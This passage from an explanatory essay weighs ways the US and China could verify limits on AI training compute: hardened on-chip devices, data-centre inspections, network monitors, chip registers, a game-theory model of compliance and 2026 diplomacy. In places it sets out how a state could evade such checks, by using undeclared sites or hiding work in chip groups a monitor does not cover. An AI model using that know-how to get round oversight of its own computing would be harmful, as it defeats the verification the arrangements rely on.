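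A simpler arrangement would use the device only to verify claims, not to enforce rules. Neither side could then stop the other's chips, and if a state broke the agreement, the others would decide how to respond. After the H20 episode, Beijing would probably find this version much easier to accept.

### Monitoring outside the chip

Some alternatives need less trust in the chip's maker. Petrie and colleagues list on-site inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, financial intelligence, and satellites or other national surveillance. States could start using many of these sooner than they could use hardened chips. Petrie and colleagues concede that states may not need flexHEGs if they trust each other enough to accept less secure methods.

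An inspected data centre is the simplest case. Inspectors count the machines, seal the racks, install cameras and read the electricity meter. Power sets a limit on how much computing is possible. Suppose that a site can draw 50 megawatts and that each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling:

50,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 36,000 chips

At 40% of their peak speed, these chips could do about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, less than a quarter of what Grok 4's training took. Chips that did twice as much work per watt would double the limit, so inspectors also need to know which chips are installed. Nvidia and Huawei would have to provide little beyond accurate specifications for this method. Server makers would have to supply delivery records, and data-centre operators would have to let foreign inspectors into buildings that contain trade secrets.

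The weakness is that a state could use chips at a site it has not declared. Al Ramiah and colleagues would address this with a global register of chips and a record of everyone who has held each one. They compare their system with the inspections that support the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. TSMC, SMIC and the chip packagers would have to report their production, and someone would have to check those reports against their orders for wafers and memory.

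Counting machines does not show what they are doing, so the two sides could also attach separate monitoring devices to the cables between servers. A monitor would record random samples of the data going into and out of each machine, and a small cluster that both sides had inspected would repeat the calculations. If 1% of the work did not match the operator's declaration, repeating 299 random samples would again give a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. Small rounding differences between machines could cause false alarms, so designers would have to document how their chips carry out each calculation.

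Each government would worry that the other's monitor was stealing its models. Two monitors in a row, one built by each side, would let each government inspect the traffic with equipment it trusted. The agreement could also limit how much data each monitor sends out of the building. At 1,000 bytes a day, copying a trillion-byte model would take about 2.7 million years. But a 32-byte encryption key would fit in the first day's message, so each side would still want to inspect the messages.

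External monitors have the advantage of working with chips already in use, including Huawei's. They don't require access to a foundry in Taiwan, but makers of network cards and switches would have to cooperate, and server makers would have to leave room for the device. However, the monitors can only report violations, not stop them, and an operator might hide work inside a group of chips whose internal links the monitor does not cover.

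### Whether rivals would keep such an agreement

Petrie and colleagues use a simple game-theory model to argue that a mutual agreement could last. They consider it stable if a state that broke it would have at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is worth less than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power.

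A short calculation gives almost the same limits. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1, and let losing the race or suffering a catastrophe be worth 0. If c is the risk of catastrophe, w the chance of winning and v the value of winning, breaking the agreement is worth:

(1 − c) × w × v = 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

At those limits, a state gains almost nothing by cheating. If faster detection cuts the chance of winning to 60%, cheating is worth only 0.81. But a government that saw just a 2% risk of catastrophe and valued victory at 2 would still cheat, because it would value cheating at about 1.18 even with fast detection. The result depends heavily on what each government believes about the danger, and chips can't verify those beliefs.

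Suppose a government with the 0.81 estimate also doubts the hardware. It thinks its rival may already be cheating undetected, and that if so, it would lose everything by keeping the agreement. If its own prospects in a race stay the same, it does better to leave once it puts the chance of cheating above 19%. The kind of suspicion Beijing expressed about the H20 could therefore end an agreement that both sides were honouring.

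People who think an agreement is achievable point to arms control. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification made extraordinary cooperation on nuclear technology possible, and that similar tools would let the two countries slow AI development without naive trust. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, with verification central because the two sides lack trust. The estimate of a few years' work in *Verification for International AI Governance* also supports this view.

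The comparison with nuclear weapons is less useful when one side is far ahead. According to figures cited by Gomes, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in 2025 and China about 15%. An agreement that froze computing power at that level would keep China at a fifth of the American total. A limit on the largest training runs would constrain the United States first, so each government has reason to prefer a different rule. China would also give American inspectors access to an industry that Washington is trying to hold back.

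Petrie and colleagues expect companies to develop the first secure systems partly to satisfy US export controls, and governments to adapt those systems later for an international agreement. This path would provide money and practical experience, but Beijing would have to trust equipment that US officials originally required to keep chips away from China. The H20 episode suggests that opening the design afterwards might not be enough to earn that trust. A joint project that began with monitors outside the chip would avoid the association with export controls.

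### Diplomacy in 2026

American and Chinese leaders have begun to discuss AI safety, but not chips. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that China announced a dialogue on AI after President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but that the US at first issued no matching statement. The paper warns that rivalry leaves such talks vulnerable to disputes over access, verification and intent.

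On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Six days later, after a three-day summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling such incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

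In November, Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A chip could not verify compliance, because the same computation can advise an officer or replace one. Washington had issued the remote-access rule earlier that week, so the two governments were cooperating on safety while in conflict over chips.

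Researchers have gone further than the governments. Four days after Bessent's remarks, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how the two countries could turn safety commitments into claims that each could check. The paper calls for research that both sides trust, and says the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. A small trial would be a realistic start. Petrie and colleagues note that even a few prototype chips would let states practise evaluating a model together.

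### Misuse by governments, and states without chips

A system that lets governments limit dangerous AI could also let them limit AI they merely dislike. O'Gara and colleagues warn that badly designed features could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. A government could, for example, refuse licences to a newspaper's data centre, or demand to know which models a political opponent was running.

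Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". They would require several major states to approve every rule, so that none could easily use the system for its own political ends. They also consider guaranteeing that some kinds of work could never be blocked. Requiring joint approval protects the states from each other, but it does less to protect citizens if all those states want the same rule, such as a ban on AI that helps people avoid censorship.

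A device that only verifies claims could still give a state new coercive power. Surveillance that needs thousands of inspectors is expensive, whereas a signed report from every chip would be cheap, and a government could punish people for what the reports revealed. The argument that such a device adds no coercive power, because a determined state can already carry out comprehensive surveillance, overlooks this difference in cost. A good safeguard would be to limit the reports to the few facts the agreement needs and let the chip's owner see everything that leaves the machine.

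Countries without a chip industry would have the least influence. A study cited by Gomes found that only 30 countries had public cloud regions with GPUs. The United States and China together had 49 such regions, almost as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. A government with no GPUs, designers or foundries could not inspect sample chips on its own or credibly threaten to make alternatives. Without a signing key, it would have to accept rules its suppliers wrote, much as Malaysian buyers must accept the US remote-access rule.

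Gomes proposes an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It could employ inspectors from countries that cannot afford their own. But the nuclear system also offers its members access to civilian technology in return for accepting inspections, and an agreement on chips would need a comparable incentive. For example, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading developer could place an advanced model on flexHEG chips in another country, which could then use the model privately and permanently but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. This access would be permanent only if the rules on the chip did not let the supplier switch it off.
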